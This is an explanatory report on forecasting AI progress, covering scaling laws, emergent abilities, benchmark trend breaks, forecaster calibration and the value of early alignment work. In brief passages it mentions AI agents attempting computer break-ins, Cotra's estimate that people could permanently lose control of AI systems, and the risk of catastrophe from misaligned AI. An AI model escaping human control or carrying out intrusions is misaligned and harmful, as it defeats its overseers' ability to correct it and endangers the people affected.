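The novices at the computer are the clearest case of a delay in use, since the models could often have scored higher without them. In the laboratory trial, both causes contributed. The models made mistakes that better models would have avoided and that a trained scientist might have caught. But on the one task where the researchers could test whether heavier use helped, the participants who used AI most did no better, so more of the same kind of use would probably not have helped much.

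For dangerous abilities, a delay in use is much less reassuring than a lack of capability. The delay can end without a new model, as soon as people learn to trust a good answer or hand the whole task to an agent. Many of the delays in this record would not slow down a criminal, who doesn't need a hospital's insurance, a regulator's permission or a colleague's approval of the code. The need for laboratory skill is a more serious obstacle because it applies to everyone, whatever their intentions. But it gives no comparable protection against computer break-ins, which an AI agent can attempt without a person doing physical work.

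## Whether trend lines could have predicted the surprises

A capability surprise can mean that AI progress departed from its earlier trend, or that forecasters ignored a trend they could have extended. The 2022 tournament offers some evidence for the second explanation, because a rule that continued current trends did better than individual participants, though many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly. A fairer test is to take measures of AI progress with several years of data, extend the trend that preceded each surprise, and compare its prediction with the actual result.

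### Scaling laws

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, has the smoothest record. Raschka (2026) explains how to compute it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Researchers give the model the start of a sentence, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the results over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

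A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as developers use more computation, data or parameters. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues published the best-known early ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For the GPT-3 models, Brown and colleagues found that

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18%. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.90, from any starting point. It would have brought GPT-3's loss down to 1.55 and raised the probability to 21%. Halving the loss would take almost two million times as much computation. Later versions of the formula add a constant,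 because some of what people write is unpredictable however large the model is.

These formulas are accurate enough to plan with. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Knowing a model's loss in advance doesn't tell a developer which skills it will have. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued this in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Their examples included GPT-3's sudden gain in three-digit addition and the MMLU scores of DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher scored about 30% with 7 billion parameters, little better than guessing, and 60% with 280 billion.

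Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a small part of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to add, so its probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002, which is too little to see on a graph. A forecaster who knew next year's loss to two decimal places would still not know whether the improvement came from arithmetic, French or slightly better guesses everywhere.

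Ganguli and colleagues worried that predictable loss gives companies the confidence to pay for larger models even though they can't predict what skills those models will have. In remarks about GPT-4.5 transcribed in *GPT 4.5*, someone at OpenAI similarly said that test loss falls predictably and that lower loss brings greater intelligence "in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

### Emergent abilities

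*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper listed many tasks on which models stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply. One task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 had at first done no better than guessing. DeepMind's Chinchilla also scored no better than chance, but the largest version of Google's PaLM did. Better prompts had already produced part of this improvement in GPT-3, so some of the jump probably came from how researchers had asked the question.

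A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the answer, and the mistakes are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

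| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80% to 95% goes from solving 11% of ten-step problems to solving 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the sudden gains became gradual. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

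This explains many jumps after the fact, but a forecaster would have to know how many steps a task has and how accurately a future model will perform each one. Forecasting 93% accuracy per step instead of 95% changes the predicted ten-step score from 60% to 48%. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters. An intruder who gets nine of the ten steps of a break-in right usually fails to get the file, so smooth improvement in skill can still change the consequences suddenly.

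OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. But on another task, judging whether a bet was wise rather than whether it paid off, models had been getting worse as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it got nearly everything right.

More recent work has not made individual skills easy to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results and found that task scores closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probability the model gives each wrong option, which ordinary loss doesn't measure. Averages over many tasks are more predictable because the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel out.

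Chance may also play a part. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. At some sizes, some runs learned a task and others did not, and larger models succeeded in a greater share of runs. Where this happens, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that a model will learn the task.

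### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages need a scale that lasts, because a benchmark becomes useless once models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For a similar index of mathematics, Epoch AI used a method that statisticians developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

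1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and a second unit raises it to 88%. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so the scale can cover several years.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the mathematics index, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve only to the data up to a certain point, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation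 and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, described the data best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

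WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and can't use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

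With data up to 1 September, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The trend line for non-reasoning models gives a score of 134 for mid-December 2024, with a 90% range from 129 to 139. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that month, a level the line would have reached about 16 months later. The smaller o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September, inside the range, so forecasters had no clear sign of a break for three months. This comparison makes the line look more accurate than a forecast made at the time would have been, because Epoch AI fitted it partly to models that came out after o1.

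Extrapolation worked again after the pace changed. In August 2025, a line through the scores of o1-mini and GPT-5 would have predicted 162.4 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since starting the line at o1 instead gives about 160, but either forecast would have been useful.

#### One break or several?

The speed-ups only roughly coincide with the release of reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% speed-up in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and a 40% speed-up in the time horizon to October 2024. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, so the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate.

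*nostalgebraist's Shortform* looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 break came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's later break is not evidence that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. If so, someone who had seen OpenAI's break could have expected other companies to follow, even without knowing when.

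#### A shared measurement artefact

Agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could share a flaw. Benchmark designers pick tasks that current models can almost do, and companies train their models on similar tasks. If companies began to train harder for such tasks in 2024, all three measures would have sped up even if general ability had not. WeirdML, which is further from what companies trained for, behaved as we would expect if this had happened. The statistical model also determines the size of an ECI point, so ten points at one end of the scale may be a bigger improvement than ten at the other.

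The objection can't account for the Navier–Stokes proof, because no company could have trained its model on the answer, and a model that was only better at familiar tests would not have solved the problem. But the proof was mathematics that a program could check, so it doesn't show that the acceleration extends to other kinds of work.

### The time horizon

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 in a year. Faisal reported a more recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by 10 in a year.

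In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. At the original rate, the best horizon would have reached just under seven hours by November 2026 and a 40-hour work week in May 2028. Faisal reported a horizon of about a work week in November 2026, which would be 18 months early if the figure refers to 50% success. But Kwa and colleagues had warned in March 2025 that the trend might have sped up during 2024. Anyone who then assumed a doubling every four months would have forecast 32 hours for November 2026, close to the reported figure. A forecaster could therefore have anticipated this surprise, but only by trusting about a year of recent data over six years of history.

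According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR drew its 170 tasks from three sources, which supplied 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks, and only seven long research problems. Nearly every task that takes people between one minute and five hours came from the software set, so a peculiarity of that set could affect the whole middle of the trend.

One such peculiarity, which Fithian found, is that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Small improvements could therefore multiply a model's horizon within that range. The best horizon had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and has grown faster since, even though each doubling is now harder, so this flaw probably makes the recent acceleration look smaller than it was. A different flaw could distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler points out that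 METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

METR has used the trend to assess safety. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development posed low risk, partly by extrapolating the horizon aggressively over the next six months. It also said it could not rule out a break in the trend caused by a better algorithm or an especially large increase in computation. Three months later, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster.

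### The pretraining-loss record

That break became public on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The factor depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range from four to ten.

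One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released the results of two years of research at once. The figures summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) give this some support. Loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less, from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If it had kept falling by 0.08 a year, OpenAI would have reached 0.76 by early 2025. It reached that level in 2026, with the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. That loss looks startlingly low after the flat years of 2023 to 2025, but the trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though based on only two models, would have predicted it sooner.

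Part of the shape may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures don't correct for this. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another possible explanation is that newer models trained on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 openly available models and found that their losses on code, web pages and other text were closely correlated, which makes that explanation less likely. Anthropic has since published its own curve, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

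The pretraining loss record barely shows the earlier break. By Mowshowitz's reading, there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, yet their ECI scores were 126 and 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison for GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The ECI, in turn, shows no break to match the fall in loss in 2026. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores can rise without much change in loss.

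Ivanov tried to separate the two kinds of progress. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the 19 models' ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of improvement of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Closed models may differ. If the estimate is roughly right, knowing future loss would give a forecaster about half of what is needed to predict the ECI.

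Even that would not identify the skills. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but has not specified what they will be. At the pace METR measured, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

### Which surprises a line would have caught

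Trend lines predicted progress well while developers were extending existing methods. They predicted GPT-3's loss almost exactly, and in 2022 a cautious extrapolation came within two points of the next year's best MATH score. The Olympiad gold of 2025 should have surprised few people who were following the contest, since Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold the previous July. The tournament participants who thought it very unlikely had made their last forecasts in October 2022, before there was any such result to extrapolate from. The experts who assumed in spring 2026 that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months had less excuse, because they already had two years of evidence for a faster rate.

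The trends broke when developers changed their methods. Minerva broke the trend on MATH in 2022, reasoning models the ECI trend in 2024, and OpenAI's new pretraining the trend in loss in 2026. People outside the companies had little chance of knowing when these breaks would come, but they could have allowed for a break of some kind.

There was no trend to extrapolate for the skills that surprised people most. The six smallest GPT-3 models scored almost nothing at three-digit addition, and a problem like Navier–Stokes is either solved or not, so there were no earlier scores. At the start of 2026, the ECI trend implied that the best models would be about ten points better by the autumn, but it did not show what those models would be able to prove.

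## How one-sided the record is and what follows for forecasts

How often AI beats forecasts depends on what people were forecasting. The table sorts the main cases by type of question and by how the outcome compared with expectations.

| Type of question | AI did more than forecast, or did it earlier | Close to the forecast | AI did less than forecast, or did it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | MATH and MMLU, 2022; FrontierMath, December 2024; virology test, 2025; Cybench and OSWorld, 2025 | MATH and MMLU, 2023 (Steinhardt's forecasts); RE-Bench and FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Altered images, 2022 (slightly); SWE-bench Verified, 2025 |
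| Mathematical milestone | Olympiad gold, 2025; Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, 2026 | Hardest Olympiad problem, 2026 | Simon and Newell's theorem, decades late |
| Measured help to people | AI's contribution to AI research, late 2026 | | AI's contribution to AI research, 2025; experienced programmers, early 2025; laboratory novices, 2025 |
| Deployment | | | Self-driving cars; radiology |
| Revenue | Three AI companies, 2025 | OpenAI in *AI 2027*, 2025 | |
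| Public reaction | | | Public concern about AI, 2025 |

Most of the upward surprises are on tasks that a program can grade. Where success depended on people changing how they work, AI mostly fell short of forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* largely accepts podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Revenue is an exception, since it suggests that AI became useful faster than either group predicted.

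People retell a forecast when its outcome was startling or its failure was famous. These cases are therefore not a random sample, and counting the entries in each column would be a mistake.

### Collections that include the dull results

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. In an analysis of the editions up to 2024, which gave half credit for partial successes, predictions about the AI industry scored highest, at 75%. Predictions about investment and about geopolitics each scored 38%, though there were only four of each.

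The failed predictions were usually wrong about timing. For example, the 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. That hadn't happened a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls. The format is biased towards misses like this, which look like downward surprises. Most of the predictions are that something will happen within a year, so a breakthrough that nobody predicted can't appear as an upward surprise. The predictions also have no probabilities attached, so a hit rate of 48% could be poor, if the writers thought the events nearly certain, or very good, if they gave them a 20% chance. The writers also grade their own predictions.

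Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* gives verdicts on 12 informal predictions that came due in 2025. Ten were wrong, and nine of those overestimated AI. One person had forecast a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but the best score was about 37%. The tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated how well models would handle word puzzles. Taylor points out that people are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future if they expect it to be impressive.

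Marking a forecast "false" also hides how far off it was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast counts as a failure in Taylor's list, but a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about eight months after his deadline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave the same 60% chance to AI solving, or just helping to solve, such a problem by 2040, a forecast that has not yet come due.

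Metaculus offers a better test because its forecasts include probabilities and many of the events it asked about did not happen. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) reports that on 41 questions about whether something would happen by a certain date, the community's probabilities implied about 17 events, and 11 happened. If those probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer events would be about 2.5%. That chance rises to 25% with the lower probabilities of a forecaster at the community's 25th percentile. Dillon called this weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much. Some results also fell short for mundane reasons. On one question nobody seemed to have tried, and on another somebody had met the technical standard but had not submitted the work to a journal.

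Metaculus later scored all 64 of its resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The community's Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same probabilities would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score is not evidence of bad calibration. Prieto, who found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power, also checked 34 questions from an earlier series in 2019 and 2020 and found no bias in either direction.

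None of these collections supports the claim that AI progress generally outpaces forecasts. But the Metaculus analyses all date from 2023 or earlier, before the first reasoning models, so they can't show whether forecasters have been too cautious since then.

### What tilts the count

Designers build benchmarks from tasks that current models mostly fail. The best score on record can't go down, so a low starting score leaves little room for a downward surprise. When forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the record was already 6.9%. The result could have been at most 5.8 points below their forecast but up to 87.3 points above it. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified left more room below than above, and that benchmark was the only one of the survey's five on which AI did worse than the median forecast.

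Questions about dates have a different problem, because only milestones that have already happened have a known date. Suppose forecasters give each of 40 milestones a median of ten years and a 10% chance of happening within two, and suppose they are right. After two years, about four milestones will have happened, all at least eight years ahead of the median, and none of the rest can be late yet.

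Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them early. Forecasters had given five of the 41 questions at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, but only two of those five had. Progress therefore looks faster than forecast if only the resolved questions are counted, but slightly slower if the outstanding ones are included. One of the three events that were expected but missing arguably should have counted as having happened, so the shortfall is also uncertain.

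Including company leaders' predictions shifts the count toward overestimates. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor marks as mostly false. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marks this as false in the relevant sense, since the number of lines is a poor measure of who did the work. Both men run companies that benefit when people expect a lot of AI. Counting such predictions adds many failures to the record, but those failures are weak evidence about ordinary forecasters, who mostly didn't believe the predictions. Murphy and colleagues report that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

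A single advance can also settle many questions at once. Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024. A week later OpenAI announced o3, which set a far higher record on FrontierMath and raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72%. Mathematics has had much larger clusters of results. According to Häggström, the results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 filled 722 manuscripts. Williams notes that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. One could count the 722 manuscripts as 722 upward surprises or as one, and the choice greatly affects what they are evidence of.

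### Three surprises or one?

Suppose an outcome in the top tenth of the forecasters' distribution has a 10% chance if they are well calibrated and a 40% chance if they underestimate AI progress. Seeing one such outcome then multiplies the odds that they underestimate progress by 4.

Three independent surprises multiply by 64 the odds that the forecasters were too cautious. But if one advance decides all three questions, either all three surprises happen or none do, so the three together are as likely as a single surprise and multiply the odds by only 4. A reader who began by giving this a 10% chance should end up at 88% in the first case and 31% in the second.

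Even a modest chance of a common cause removes most of the evidence. Say there is a 10% chance that one advance decided all three questions, and that otherwise they were independent. The probability of three surprises is then

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 1.1%

for well-calibrated forecasters and

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4³ = 9.8%

for cautious ones. The odds rise by a factor of about 9 instead of 64, because a common cause is by far the easiest way for a well-calibrated forecaster to be surprised three times running.

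The Olympiad gold and the two famous proofs of 2026 all came from models that reason at length, so they are closer to one surprise than to three. Minerva's MATH score is better evidence of a separate forecasting mistake, because it came two years before the first reasoning models. GPT-4's MMLU score and the 2026 improvement in OpenAI's pretraining may also reflect separate mistakes. Three or four separate advances make it likely that forecasters have been too cautious about tasks that a program can mark. But they are much weaker evidence than a dozen separate results would be, and they provide little evidence about the other rows of the table.

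### Predictable surprise

A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Anyone who expects the next AI result to beat their median should already have raised it, so a well-calibrated forecaster can't expect to be surprised in a known direction.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that, contrary to a common belief, a good reasoner can predict which way new evidence will move their probability for a single event, as long as the average expected change is zero. Suppose you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and are about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that your estimate will rise by 1 point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99. The average change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, even though your estimate will almost certainly rise.

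Carlsmith uses this to criticise a pattern he noticed in himself and others. A new model comes out, people find it impressive, and they become more worried that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but many of them had expected it to be about that good.

His example was GPT-6, which was then years away. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But a distant model isn't frightening, so they may guess that they would put the chance at only 20% after seeing a scary smart GPT-6, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. If the model then arrives as expected and they raise their estimate to 50%, their earlier estimate was too low by their own standards.

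Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these numbers implied that he would put the danger at only about 8% if such systems arrived. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

The same rule limits how likely an estimate is to grow by a given factor. If there is a chance q that your probability p will later be x times as high, that possibility alone contributes q × x × p to the average of your possible later estimates. That average has to equal p, so q can't be more than 1/x. Someone who now gives a catastrophe a 1% chance should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever give it 10%.

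This rule is most demanding for people who are very confident. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the risk at one in five million, so he should have expected at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise his estimate to 0.2%. A sceptic can't consistently hold an estimate that low while also thinking that an impressive new model is likely and would raise it to 1%. Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk this way is sound. Carlsmith applies the rule equally to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. They must also be nearly certain that they will never see much reason for hope.

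#### When growing worry is reasonable

Someone who expects advanced AI but thinks it will probably be safe should expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. Most likely you will see no sign, and your estimate of the risk will rise to 10%. That is only 2 points, so if your estimate jumped to 50% instead, you either learned something else or were wrong before.

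A commenter on the essay offered a different defence of predictable errors, citing work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets' forecasts of interest rates. If what is being forecast changes slowly, even a rational forecaster may err repeatedly in the same direction while learning about the change. AI forecasters may have been in this position. Someone who believed that time horizons doubled every seven months would have forecast too low several times before being sure the pace had changed. This defence no longer applies once there are years of data on the new pace.

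Carlsmith also warns against defending an old probability estimate just to stay consistent. People make up many of their probabilities on the spot, and a big change may mean only that the first estimate was bad. In that case, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and use the better number.

### Earlier dates or wider ranges

People surprised by fast progress often move their expected dates earlier. That is the right correction if outcomes keep coming earlier than forecast. If outcomes fall far from the forecast in both directions, the ranges were too narrow, and the median may have been fine.

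Metaculus's early record fits the second description. Of the 16 numerical questions Dillon examined, eight showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower. Only two results fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight would be expected. If the questions were unrelated, well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly on about one in 480 such sets of questions. Those two questions both asked how many papers would appear on a topic in a year, which is easier to extrapolate than most things in AI.

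Widening a range can matter almost as much as moving the median. Suppose a forecaster's median estimate for reaching a milestone is 16 years, with an 80% range of 8 to 32 years, and their uncertainty about the waiting time follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the effect of each correction.

| Forecast | Median | 80% range | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
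|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 years | 8 to 32 years | 2% | 2% |
| Wider range | 16 years | 4 to 64 years | 14% | 15% |
| Earlier median | 8 years | 4 to 16 years | 19% | less than 0.1% |

Both corrections make an early arrival much more likely, but only the wider range also allows for a very long wait. Forecasters should be reluctant to rule out such a wait, because AI progress has sometimes been slower than people expected as well as faster.

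Readers who look only at the median can also mistake an uncertain forecast for a confident late one. The median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was in 2035, but its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. If the question resolves before 2030, the surprise will be only about 1.9 bits, far less than a nine-year error in the median would suggest.

The case for earlier dates is good for tasks that a program can grade, where forecasts since 2022 have mostly underestimated progress. It is much weaker for deployment. In an interview with FRI, the superforecaster Dan Mayland compared AI in self-driving cars to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless cars to become almost universal eventually, but more slowly than the technology improves. Someone who shares that view should move the date for a capability earlier by more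 than the date for its widespread use.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that in her forecasts for 2025 she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue. She noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom and of the errors she thought she had made in earlier years. Traders betting on P versus NP may also have overcorrected after the Riemann proof. By Carlsmith's rule, traders who put the probability of a resolution before 2028 at 5% should have given at most a 10% chance that this probability would later reach 50%. Mowshowitz thought the new odds were too high for the next few weeks (16% for a verified result by the end of 2026) and too low for 2029 and beyond. If he is right, traders reacted to the surprise mainly by expecting another one immediately.

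### From capabilities to danger

If people who forecast well over a few years also shared a view of the distant future, there would be some reason to trust that view. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

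This result weakens the case for trusting the views of the tournament's domain experts on AI risk over those of its superforecasters. The experts were less surprised by AI progress, but they were no more accurate overall. However, only a few of the resolved questions were about AI, so someone could be unusually good at forecasting AI and still look average overall. More questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of AI risk.

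Forecasters who expect slow progress can still expect substantial harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, although superforecasters had been the more surprised group in 2022. An event of that size would be far short of human extinction and need not involve misaligned AI.

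The best way to connect a capability to a danger is to ask forecasters beforehand how much the capability would change their estimate of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) did this in biosecurity, so when AI succeeded on the virology test earlier than expected, the surprise had a stated connection to danger that a high score in mathematics lacks. That connection is only as reliable as the forecasters' judgement, and a later panel did not give a higher estimate of the risk.

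Direct measures of danger are scarce and can disappear. The AI Digest survey for 2025 included a question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but Epoch AI could not score it because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April. Predictions of danger can also be too early. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in 2025 that AI able to cause hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage seemed likely to arrive that year, but Taylor judged the prediction probably false.

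In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra was unusually explicit about the intermediate steps. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some population of AI systems by then. She thought this loss of control would happen mainly if automated research quickly produced AI far more capable than people. If it could happen only that way, seeing AI research automated would raise her estimate from 0.5% to 5%. That is a 10% chance of a tenfold increase, the most that Carlsmith's rule allows. A surprising proof or exam score should also raise her estimate of losing control, but only to the extent that it makes automated research more likely.

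## Whether surprise justifies alignment work before risks are visible

A forecaster surprised by AI capabilities may decide that dangerous systems could arrive sooner than expected. Even then, starting alignment research now makes sense only if the research will still be useful when those systems exist and achieves more than waiting or another precaution would.

### What an early start is worth

Suppose alignment methods for dangerous systems take eight years to develop, and a forecaster puts the chance of such systems arriving within eight years at 5%. If surprising results lead the forecaster to raise this to 20%, the chance that the methods will be late quadruples, even if researchers start today. But forecasters can make even a revision about this large just by widening a range of arrival dates that was too narrow.

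If the systems arrive within eight years, the methods will be late whether researchers start now or wait. Starting now makes the difference only if the systems arrive after researchers who start now would have finished but before those who wait would have. The quadrupling therefore doesn't measure the value of starting today. The table compares starting today with starting in four years, assuming that the chance of the systems arriving in a given year, if they haven't already, is the same every year.

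| Chance of dangerous systems within 8 years | Chance of being late if work starts today | Chance of being late if work starts in 4 years | Reduction from starting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.4% | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 20% | 28.4% | 8.4 points |

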